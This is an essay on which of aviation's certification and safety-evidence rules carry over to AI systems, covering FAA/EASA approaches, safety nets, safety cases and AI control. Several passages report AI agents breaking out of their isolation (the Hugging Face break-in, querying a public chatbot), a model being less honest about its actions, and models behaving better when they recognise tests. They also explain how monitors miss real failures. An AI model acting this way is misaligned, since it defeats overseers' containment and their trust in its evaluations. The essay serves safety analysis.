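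The FAA has agreed on how to approve one such function. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that suggests an efficient cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins and the FAA chose it as a trial because the pilot can ignore the suggestion, which puts it at level D. Collins documented the network's design, intended conditions, training data and test results, and recorded the agreed method of compliance with the FAA in an FAA issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, stress that the network got no concessions for being only part of a larger system.

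Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation on the seventh draft, the first issue covers only supervised learning that does not adapt in service, at level C or below, and leaves out information security and human factors. The committee had received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and was aiming to publish in June 2026, though EUROCAE's website had listed a target of 31 December.

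Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects that the draft focuses more on how developers build a model than on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to measure properties of the model itself, such as its expected error and how much its output moves when an input changes slightly. The objection seems reasonable, because reviewers can't read a neural network to check that a good process led to a good result.

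### What an applicant has to show

All three bodies begin with frozen weights (weights are the numbers that training adjusts). *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using a network that spots other aircraft in camera images. The network's output depends on the training code, the starting weights, the training data, the code that runs it and the current image. If the software is deterministic and no longer learns, only the image can vary in flight. The network is then a fixed mathematical function, so a result from last year's test still holds for the same image today. Freezing the weights therefore restores something like stable physical laws inside the software, provided it runs identically on the aircraft's computer. EASA wants applicants to show that moving a model from the training computer to the aircraft has not made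 it worse, and to reassess the evidence whenever the aircraft's hardware or software platform changes.

Next, the applicant writes down the operational design domain, the conditions under which the regulator will approve the function to work. For the aircraft detector, Gariel and colleagues list location, weather, time of day, traffic, and the characteristics of the other aircraft and the camera. They ask for every external condition the system may encounter and how often it is expected to encounter each one. The domain therefore serves as both a design envelope and an operational profile. It also partly replaces tracing code to requirements. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability in its proposed third issue. Engineers can tell whether an output arose in the declared conditions even if they can't tell which rule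 produced it.

The applicant then has to show that the data cover this domain. Gariel and colleagues want the final test images to come from separate flights, and preferably from an independent party, so that the network cannot pass by having memorised them. Six conditions with five categories each give 15,625 combinations. By the 3/n rule, showing an error rate below 1% in one combination takes about 300 independent images without an error, or 4.7 million images for all combinations. Successive frames from one flight are too alike to count as independent.

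Code coverage, the share of a program that its tests have run, is a standard measure for conventional software but does not help with neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a network uses every neuron to process every input, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

During use, a monitor should detect when conditions leave the domain. This is easy for altitude or speed but hard for an unfamiliar image. In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) notes that simple detectors often give familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapping scores. Valentin also asks whether a monitor should reject a new combination of familiar features, even if the network handles it well. For instance, a network might have seen snow by day and clear runways by night, but never snow at night.

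When the monitor raises an alarm, a conventional fallback, such as an older algorithm or the pilot, has to take over. Suppose a network gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of those answers. If their errors are independent, a dangerous answer gets through once in ten million hours. That rate is acceptable for a hazardous failure condition but a hundred times too high for a catastrophic one. The errors may not be independent, because fog on the camera could confuse both at once. A human fallback also needs enough time and information. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

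Neither the domain nor the data justifies assuming that there is no adaptive attacker. Gariel and colleagues consider it impossible for an adversary to systematically alter large parts of an image of the sky. That is plausible for a whole image, but someone could still paint a confusing pattern on their own aircraft. The joint standard leaves security to a later group. For now, aviation mostly deals with attackers by choosing tasks in which they have little control over the input.

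### A table of 36 million answers

ACAS X, the successor to the collision-warning system on today's airliners, shows how far narrowing can go. Its designers described encounters between two aircraft as a mathematical decision problem and had a computer calculate the best advice for every situation. The resulting table takes up hundreds of gigabytes in its raw form, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less space.

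*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) uses two simplified, openly available versions. The horizontal version describes an encounter with seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advisory. It outputs one of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. The designers fixed both speeds and trained a separate network for each combination of eight times and five previous advisories, so each of the 40 networks has only three inputs. The vertical version has nine networks with four inputs each.

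An early way to gain confidence in such networks was to prove general properties, for instance that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Christensen and colleagues credit a program called Reluplex with proving ten properties. But in the original results, published in 2017, Katz and colleagues proved most of the properties, found counterexamples to others and ran out of time on one. The computing needed for such proofs grows exponentially with the size of the network. Even ten proofs would not show whether the network agrees with the table everywhere else.

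In 2021 Damour and colleagues tried to show that their networks fully agreed with the table for part of the horizontal problem. They fixed the speeds and the time, divided the remaining conditions into 304,000 boxes, and used verification programs to check each box. Their two best networks agreed with the table in about 95% and 96% of cases. For any box they could not verify, they stored the table's original answers and had the software check those before using a network.

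Christensen and colleagues use the same idea, which they call a Safety Net, but simply run every network on every point in its table. Wherever the network is wrong, they store the right answer in a list of exceptions.

| | Horizontal version | Vertical version |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
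| Exceptions, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The combined system gives the table's answer at every point, so nobody has to estimate how well the networks generalise. For the same reason, the researchers could train and test on identical data, which would invalidate an ordinary evaluation. Even an inaccurate network would pass with a longer list of exceptions. A regulator would in effect be approving a compressed file in which engineers have checked every entry.

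The guarantee covers only the grid points. Real aircraft also fly between them, so the software rounds each situation to the nearest point. The horizontal table has 41 values for each angle, about 9 degrees apart on average, so rounding can shift a bearing by about 4.5 degrees. For an aircraft 20,000 feet away, that shift is nearly 1,600 feet sideways. The 2021 method covered whole regions between the points, though for far fewer conditions. Christensen and colleagues also warn that the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion points, compared with 53,792 for each of their networks.

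The other gap is that the table is only as accurate as the model of flight used to build it. The example assumes that both aircraft broadcast their positions, which normally come from satellite navigation. If someone spoofs the signal, the software will look up the answer for the wrong position, even if the table is correct.

### Could a general-purpose model be narrowed in this way?

It is impossible to test a language model on every input. If a prompt has 100 tokens and each can take 100,000 values, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts. There is also no table of correct answers to check the results against.

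Freezing is easier, because a developer can leave a model's weights unchanged after release. But many applications let a model keep notes, search the web or read a user's files, and it may later behave differently because of something it has saved or read. The whole system may therefore still be what the FAA calls "learning", even though the weights are "learned".

A company can also define a domain for a chatbot, such as questions about hotel bookings, but it is difficult to detect when a message falls outside it. Software can compare an altitude with a limit, whereas deciding whether a message is really about a booking takes judgement, usually by another language model. Adaptive attackers have broken most such filters. When a message is out of domain, a chatbot can refuse or hand the user to a member of staff, but an agent that has already moved half of a company's files may have no safe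 state to return to.

Restricting a system's output works better than restricting its input. Suppose an airline uses a language model to sort maintenance reports into 20 categories, and ordinary software rejects any other answer. A strange or malicious report can still end up in the wrong category, but it can't make the system send an email or order a part. The airline can therefore bound the harm without knowing how the model will respond to each input. If a wrong category could delay an urgent repair, an engineer would still have to read the reports.

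EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if something independent fully verifies its output. For example, a general-purpose model could write a mathematical proof and a proof-checking program could verify it, so nobody would have to trust the model. Such full checks exist for few tasks, and rarely for advice or actions in the world.

EASA's draft reflects these limits. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft says that artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified", but cautiously leaves room for existing language models in uses of limited criticality. Each restriction also removes some of the flexibility that leads people to choose a general-purpose model. An airline that only wants its reports sorted could often train a small supervised network instead and apply aviation's methods for learned software more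 or less directly.

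## Which rules of aviation evidence still hold for AI systems?

A rule of evidence is an accepted practice for producing, judging or using safety evidence. Only some of aviation's rules would work in a world without measured weather or stable physics. One can identify them by stating what each rule helps engineers conclude, naming the precondition behind that conclusion, and checking what still holds without it.

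For example, the one-in-a-billion figure for a system failure during a severe gust came from multiplying the chance of the failure, one in 10,000, by the chance of the gust, one in 100,000. If engineers can't assume the two are independent, they know only that the two can't coincide more often than gusts occur, which is once in 100,000 hours. If somebody could cause the gust at will, its past frequency would be irrelevant too, and the limit would rise to the failure rate of one hour in 10,000.

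Here are the results for eleven rules:

| Rule | What engineers conclude | Precondition | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the exact configuration tested | The result belongs to this article | None | Everything, until the system changes |
| Fix the pass criteria before the test | Nobody moved the mark to obtain a pass | None | Everything |
| Have an independent person make the finding | The applicant's interests did not decide it | None | Everything, if the reviewer has full access |
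| Write down and justify assumptions | Reviewers can see what the conclusion depends on | None | Everything |
| Correct the cause of each incident | The same cause will not produce another accident | Stable physical laws, no adaptive attacker | Protection against exact repeats |
| Assume that any single part fails | No single failure causes a catastrophe | No adaptive attacker, because the other parts must fail independently | The same conclusion, if some safeguard works whatever the model does |
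| Treat a design condition as certain | The design is safe in that condition, however common it is | Measured environment, which limits the severity | The same conclusion, up to a severity that somebody has to choose |
| Multiply the highest expected load by 1.5 | The structure tolerates small errors | Measured environment, stable physical laws | A margin of unknown value |
| Interpolate between tested points | The design is also safe between them | Smooth behaviour, same behaviour in tests and use | Results at the tested points |
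| Treat the failure rate as constant | Past hours predict future hours | Stable physical laws, measured environment, no adaptive attacker | A rate for one version in one period |
| Multiply probabilities | Two rare events almost never coincide | Measured environment, no adaptive attacker | An upper limit, equal to the smallest probability that is still known |

### Evidence about a system that changes every week

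Four of these rules don't depend on any of the preconditions, because they concern what people do with evidence. Hosted models, which run on the developer's computers and which customers reach over the internet, are a hard test for them. A hosted model's answers depend on the model file, the instructions that the developer places before every conversation, the tools, the filters and the harness, and the developer may change any of these in a given week. If the developer makes one update a week and outside testers need three weeks to examine the service, customers will be using a version three updates newer by the time the testers report.

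Without a record of the system's configuration, nobody could tell which version the results describe. Bloomfield and Rushby count such records among the minimum requirements for trusting any system. The FAA's guidance on similarity suggests how to use them. An applicant who relies on the service history of an approved system must list how the new system differs from it and explain why the history still applies.

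A developer could do the same for each update, although small differences may matter more than they seem to. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which minor syntax changes made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%. A developer would therefore need to repeat some tests even after only rewording an instruction.

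Another approach is to write an expiry condition into the claim. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a case that allows for a year of expected improvements in prompts and harnesses, as well as some further training. The developer must prepare a new case once the total improvement exceeds this allowance, but not for each weekly change. The size of the allowance is hard to choose because nobody has a law for predicting how much a model can improve after release.

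Frequent updates also limit what a service record can show. Suppose a chatbot is updated weekly and holds a million conversations a week without a serious failure. By the 3/n rule, one week supports a failure rate below 3 in a million. A full year would support a rate below 3 in 52 million, but only if all 52 versions behaved alike. If nobody can show that they did, the count restarts with each update.

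Developers can set their criteria in advance as easily for an update as for a new model, but they have to be careful about what they publish. Aircraft manufacturers know that a wing must carry 1.5 times the highest load expected in service, and they design wings to pass that test. This does no harm, because a wing that carries the load in a test rig will also carry it in the air. A developer who trains a model on a known test, however, may teach it only to pass that test. A regulator could publish the criterion and keep the test questions secret, as school examiners do.

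One convenient criterion is that a new model must do no worse than the last one. Thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld in September, did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, partly because it was less honest about what it had done.

Comparing a new model with an old one doesn't require forecasting how often either will misbehave in use, but it does assume that the test distorts both results equally. Suppose the old model misbehaves in 4% of cases and recognises half of the tests, while the new one misbehaves in 10% and recognises 90%. If neither misbehaves when it recognises a test, the measured rates are 2% and 1%. The new model then appears to misbehave half as often as the old one, although it actually misbehaves two and a half times as often.

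Requiring independent findings raises a new problem when the reviewer is a program, because the reviewer could be a copy of the model it examines, and its findings would then hardly be independent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that automated investigators already examine OpenAI's alerts, and that the company expects models to do most of its security work soon.

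Writing down assumptions is more useful when the preconditions are missing. If nobody can validate an important assumption, the FAA tells applicants to make the analysis or the design more cautious, or to show that the conclusion holds across the whole range of uncertainty. Suppose an airline's model miscategorizes one maintenance report in 200 during tests. If an engineer reads every report within a day anyway, even one error in five would cause only short delays, so the airline doesn't need to know whether the error rate will be the same in use.

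For new kinds of system, the FAA also lets manufacturers start with extra precautions and relax them once they have data from service, for instance by inspecting a part less often. An AI developer could likewise start with few users and tight limits. But relaxing the limits assumes that the model will behave as well without them. A model might behave better because it is being checked, whereas an upcoming inspection doesn't affect how fast a mechanical part wears.

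### Correcting one gap at a time

Fixing problems after incidents can work for AI, but the fixes may not last the way aviation's fixes for ice and metal fatigue do. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Help Net Security, it strengthened the isolation of untrusted code, restricted network access and extended its monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity. In September, another agent found a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

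OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models, the most capable ones, without live internet access. It adds that developers should not rely on isolation alone.

Unlike ice, an agent trying to finish a task may test many routes, so closing one protects only against that route. Cutting the connection doesn't require OpenAI to predict which route an agent will try. The company had in effect moved from correcting individual faults to assuming that the model would misuse any connection it had.

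### Assuming failure instead of estimating it

Aviation has long made assumptions of this kind. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and to show that the failure would not be catastrophic. In the early years, engineers assessed aircraft systems against a single-fault criterion or the broader idea of fail-safe design, and the FAA added numerical probability targets only as systems became more complex.

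The single-failure rule doesn't require an estimate of how often a failure occurs, so it avoids most of the problems with AI test results. A developer can assume that a model will do the most harmful thing its access allows, then show that no catastrophe would follow. In a similar approach called AI control, researchers design checks that should hold even if the model is trying to defeat them.

As an exception, the FAA lets an applicant leave out a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude without hesitation that it could not happen. The applicant may not use a probability to make that judgement. Engineers can make it about some mechanical parts, but nobody knows enough about a large language model to rule out deception in this way, so developers would have to assume it.

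The rule still requires something to work after the failure, which is harder to ensure for AI. A misbehaving model may look for a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs, whereas an engine fire does not adapt to get past a firewall. A more capable model can do more damage and is also more likely to escape, so the harmful behavior and the sandbox failure have a common cause.

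OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its sandboxes, access the internet and contact agents they should be unable to reach. As with other attempts to break a defence, a failed attempt does not show that a better one would fail. The safest safeguards are those that depend least on the model's ability, such as a program that accepts only a fixed set of answers.

Treating a condition as certain has a similar limit. The FAA makes engineers assume that ice is present, but no more severe than certification standards and past practice have established. A developer can assume that every user is an attacker, but must still say how skilled the attacker is. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest borrowing the "design basis threat" from nuclear safety, the worst threat a plant's designers must plan for. They warn that listing enough such threats for AI may be difficult.

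A developer could avoid setting this limit by assuming that every safeguard fails. The argument would then depend entirely on what the model can do, but failing a capability test does not prove that a model lacks the capability. The assumption makes little difference for a model that can only sort reports, but it could make approval impossible for one that might help someone make a biological weapon.

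### When a thousand copies count as one

Under the FAA's definition, a single failure includes any set of failures that the applicant can't show to be independent. The agency lists design errors among the common causes that applicants must consider. Two engines of one type share a design but wear separately, whereas copies of a model have identical weights.

Suppose a model wrongly approves a dangerous command one time in 1,000, and a company lets a command through only if three copies approve it. If the copies made errors independently, all three would be wrong one time in a billion. Under the FAA's definition, the company would have to assume an error rate of one in 1,000 until it showed that the rate was lower.

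Copies of a model can give different answers to the same question because developers usually build some randomness into its choice of words. Suppose half of the model's errors come from this randomness and half from commands it always gets wrong. Voting among the copies removes nearly all the random errors but none of the others, so a failure rate of one in 1,000 falls only to about one in 2,000.

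Using a different model for each vote would probably help more, but it is hard to say how much. Bloomfield and Rushby expect diverse systems to be more reliable, though they warn that engineers can't simply assume the systems fail independently. Models from different companies learn from overlapping text and can share weaknesses. Jailbreaks that Andy Zou and colleagues developed on openly available models in 2023 also worked on several commercial chatbots.

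The definition applies to consequences as well. If each copy of an agent may transfer up to $10,000 without approval, a mistake by one copy is a nuisance, but the same mistake by 100,000 copies could transfer $1 billion. The FAA warns that failures with minor or major effects on their own can be catastrophic in combination. A developer who assesses only one copy would therefore put the failure in the wrong severity class.

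Copies can also fail at the same time, for instance after a faulty update. Bloomfield and Rushby use the security company CrowdStrike as a warning, because one of its updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Developers can reduce this risk by updating a few copies first. The bank could also use software that does not depend on the model to limit the total that all copies may transfer in an hour.

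The FAA also asks applicants to look for events that could disable both a system and its safeguard. An AI system and a monitor built from the same model could clearly fail together. The monitor may still catch many errors, but it should not count as a second safeguard until the developer has shown that it catches the errors the model actually makes.

### What the extrapolating rules would need

Setting a safety factor like the 1.5 for wings requires a record of how wrong earlier estimates were. Developers could build one by comparing each model's capability score at release with the best score anyone obtained from it a year later. Suppose the later score was never more than five times the first for 20 models. By the 3/n rule, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 15% of models would exceed a fivefold margin. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 models without an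 exception, and either limit would apply to new models only if they resembled the earlier ones.

Interpolating between test results would require a measure of similarity along which behaviour changes gradually, and nobody has found one yet. The switches between refusal and compliance that Levy and Perl cite show that the safe distance between test points may be short. For now, the most defensible claim is one limited to the kinds of input that testers sampled.

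A developer can treat a failure rate as constant only if the model and the way people use it stay the same, and neither is likely to do so for long. If someone publishes a jailbreak on the thirtieth day, a low failure rate in the first month is a poor guide to the second. The developer could instead rely on each measured rate only briefly and then measure again. This works for common errors but not for rare ones, because a short period contains too few conversations to reveal them.

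Before multiplying a model's probability of failure by its monitor's, a developer would need to know how often the monitor misses real failures, which may be harder to spot than failures planted to test it. Suppose the model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks and the monitor misses 1% of planted failures. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected failure in a million tasks. If the monitor misses 30% of real failures, the rate is 30 in a million.

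The monitor would have to catch about 300 real failures in a row before we could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, and collecting that many would take about three million tasks. The result would apply only to accidental failures, because an attacker could look for inputs that defeat both the model and the monitor.

### A certificate from random samples

Levy and Perl propose a way to apply aviation's numerical approach to AI. A public authority chooses an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of disturbances the system must tolerate. The developer then tests random samples and receives a certificate only if the calculated upper limit on the failure rate is no higher than δ.

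A car's emergency braking system, for example, must recognise pedestrians despite glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. A program makes many slightly disturbed copies of each image and, for each copy, records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and transforms them if they don't. If the original or transformed scores fit, the program uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would reach a chosen level of confidence.

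The bell curve lets the developer estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample, but the estimate assumes that the curve also fits scores far outside the observed range. Suppose one disturbed image in a million makes the network fail completely. A sample of 1,000 would miss all such images 99.9% of the time. The sampled scores might still fit a bell curve and give an estimated failure rate of one in a billion, a thousand times too low.

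Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails when the scores are not normal. This often happens when someone tests a language model with random typing errors. In one such experiment, the method was still accurate, estimating 94.44% for a true value of 94.61%. But the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times a failure rate of one in a billion, so the method's accuracy at ordinary rates does not show that it works for catastrophic ones.

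If the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing or changing the range of disturbances until they are, for instance by replacing words with similar ones instead of adding typing errors. They want the certificate to list any region it leaves out. That disclosure is honest, but the certificate would still not cover the typing errors that users make.

The method also averages its estimates over many images, and it needs enough images to bound the error in that average. It uses Hoeffding's inequality for this, which gives the number of images as

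n = ln(1/α) / (2δ²),

where α is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. This is the number needed even if the estimated failure rate is zero. With α = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁹, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. Counting errors directly would be far cheaper, because 4.6 billion independent images without one would support the same claim.

The units also don't match. The test measures failures per image, while the target in the braking example is one in a billion per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If every error counted and errors were independent, a failure rate of one in a billion per image would mean about one failure every 10,000 hours.

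The framework excludes deliberate attacks, as the FAA's system safety guidance does. This is fairly reasonable for a braking system, because sun glare occurs regardless of where the network is weak, and engineers can measure how often drivers meet it. The same exclusion would leave out much of the risk from a public chatbot. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept, without test results from a real vehicle.

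The first stage is stronger than the statistical method. The public would know what failure rate the authority accepts and which conditions the certificate covers before anyone runs a test. A developer could not lower the standard after seeing the result, and someone else could repeat the test. Regulators could adopt this stage even if they rejected the statistical method's bell curve.

### A certification basis for AI models

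*Certified Safe* (2024) borrows the FAA's procedure more directly. Developers would need permission before any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing. The application would describe the model, the training schedule, the expected growth in its capabilities, and the safety and security measures. During training, the regulator and developer would agree on a list of requirements for that model, called the certification basis, and on an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating how the developer may release it, and instructions for keeping it safe in use.

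For an aircraft, most of the certification basis already exists when the manufacturer applies. A regulator of AI models would have to write nearly all of it as special conditions. *Certified Safe* lists this among its main challenges, along with designing reliable experiments. The procedure would mostly follow rules that still hold, such as recording the configuration and having an independent regulator judge the results. But a pass would support a conclusion about public use only if the experiments predicted how the model behaves there.

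If the regulator and developer are still negotiating requirements after the developer has started seeing results, the developer may argue for tests the model is likely to pass. The regulator could reduce this risk by fixing the main requirements when it authorises training.

Asking the developer to forecast how the model's capabilities will grow may be the most useful part of the proposal. The regulator could compare the forecast with tests of versions saved during training. If the model were much more capable than expected, training could stop, much as a test crew stops when an aeroplane's damping is lower than predicted. Such a surprise is informative even if nobody knows how the test scores relate to public use. Results that match the forecast give only limited reassurance, because an ability may grow without affecting any of the tests.

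Requiring permission before training would also cover accidents inside the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a regulator who first examined models at release would have been too late.

### Safety cases and missing hazards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues divide it into a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In their sketch, the objective is that a model has less than one chance in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the 3/n rule, showing this directly would take 30 million years of service without such an event. The sketch instead uses the argument that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause one, and that argument depends on capability tests.

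OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. By November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases.

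*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the September guidelines. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case must look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report, and the training team must reply. Any senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. A newly discovered weakness that could invalidate a case must trigger plans to pause all the training it affects.

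Most of these measures don't depend on aviation's preconditions. The automatic stop is especially sound because it treats silence as a sign of danger, so it works even if no one notices the alert. The vetoes are weaker because everyone who holds one works for the company. Auditors would have enough access to check the claims. Thezvi was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would be a great improvement.

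*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers have adapted safety cases, and argues that aviation's experience supports using them for AI only if developers also adopt the methods behind them. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and revise it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written safety cases for release, arguing that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence.

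OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism, because they apply before and during training. Feakins and colleagues also found a published case that claims a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks and cites evidence for this, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. In that argument, the developer would have to explain why a test result should hold for other users with other tools, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

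Critics have long worried that safety cases create false confidence. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that they harm people's thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a good safety case involves collecting evidence, and that his criticism applies to "paper safety", in which people write documents to justify a decision they have already made.

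One protection is to include objections in the document itself. Bloomfield and Rushby use "defeaters", explicit objections to any step in the argument. The developer must refute each one or accept it as a remaining risk. OpenAI's dissenting report could serve the same purpose if its author has enough time and no reason to fear the consequences of finding a serious problem.

Bloomfield and Rushby see a larger gap in the work that comes before the argument. They rank hazard analysis, the validation of safety requirements and the overall safety case as the most important and failure-prone parts of safety engineering. They found these largely missing from AI frameworks in 2024. Even "guaranteed safe AI", an unusually ambitious research programme based on mathematical proof, explicitly covered only three of the eight steps they describe.

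Hazard analysis does not require a probability. For an agent that sends emails, an analyst could ask what happens if it sends nothing, writes to the wrong person, attaches a confidential file or sends the same message 10,000 times. Each answer leads to a requirement, such as a limit on the number of messages per hour. Engineers can do this without understanding how the model works, but they need to know what it is connected to. Developers of general-purpose models often don't know this, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend analysing a range of representative uses in detail.

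Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite attempts to combine them. A hazard list for AI needs to cover both accidents and attacks, because an agent may send a confidential file by mistake or because an attacker has asked for it. Limiting which files the agent can attach would help in either case, but the evidence that the limit works would have to include attempts to get around it.

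### Complexity or an opponent

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that safety engineering is the right template for AI. He argues that safety engineering mainly deals with complicated systems made of many parts that engineers understand, whereas an AI system may have a fairly simple structure whose main part is a model that nobody understands well. In his view, the danger also comes from an opponent, which may be a person or the model itself. He considers information security a poor template too, because although it deals with attackers, it is also mostly about managing complexity.

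His argument is strong against the rules that extrapolate, especially the multiplication of probabilities, but weaker against the single-failure rule, because developers can apply that rule to a part they do not understand.

Real AI systems have also become more complicated than the ones he described. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reduced standing access rights, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and began improving its security logs, according to Help Net Security. These are ordinary ways to manage a complicated computer network, and they were necessary because the agents could exploit that complexity.

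Others reply to Shlegeris that AI systems might not always have to be treated as opponents. In their view, researchers don't yet know how to make models reliably safe, but alignment research exists to find out, and the comparison with aviation is useful because it shows how much they still have to learn. Such research could improve the model's own behaviour, but it would not remove human attackers.

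The way organisations protect themselves against their own staff may be a closer model for AI systems than either aviation or information security. A bank requires a second signature for large payments and limits what either person can do alone, without estimating how often its treasurer will steal. This is much like the single-failure rule, applied to someone who may be trying to get around it. The second signature works because it comes from a different person, who might refuse. If an AI agent requests a payment, a copy of the same agent should not approve it.
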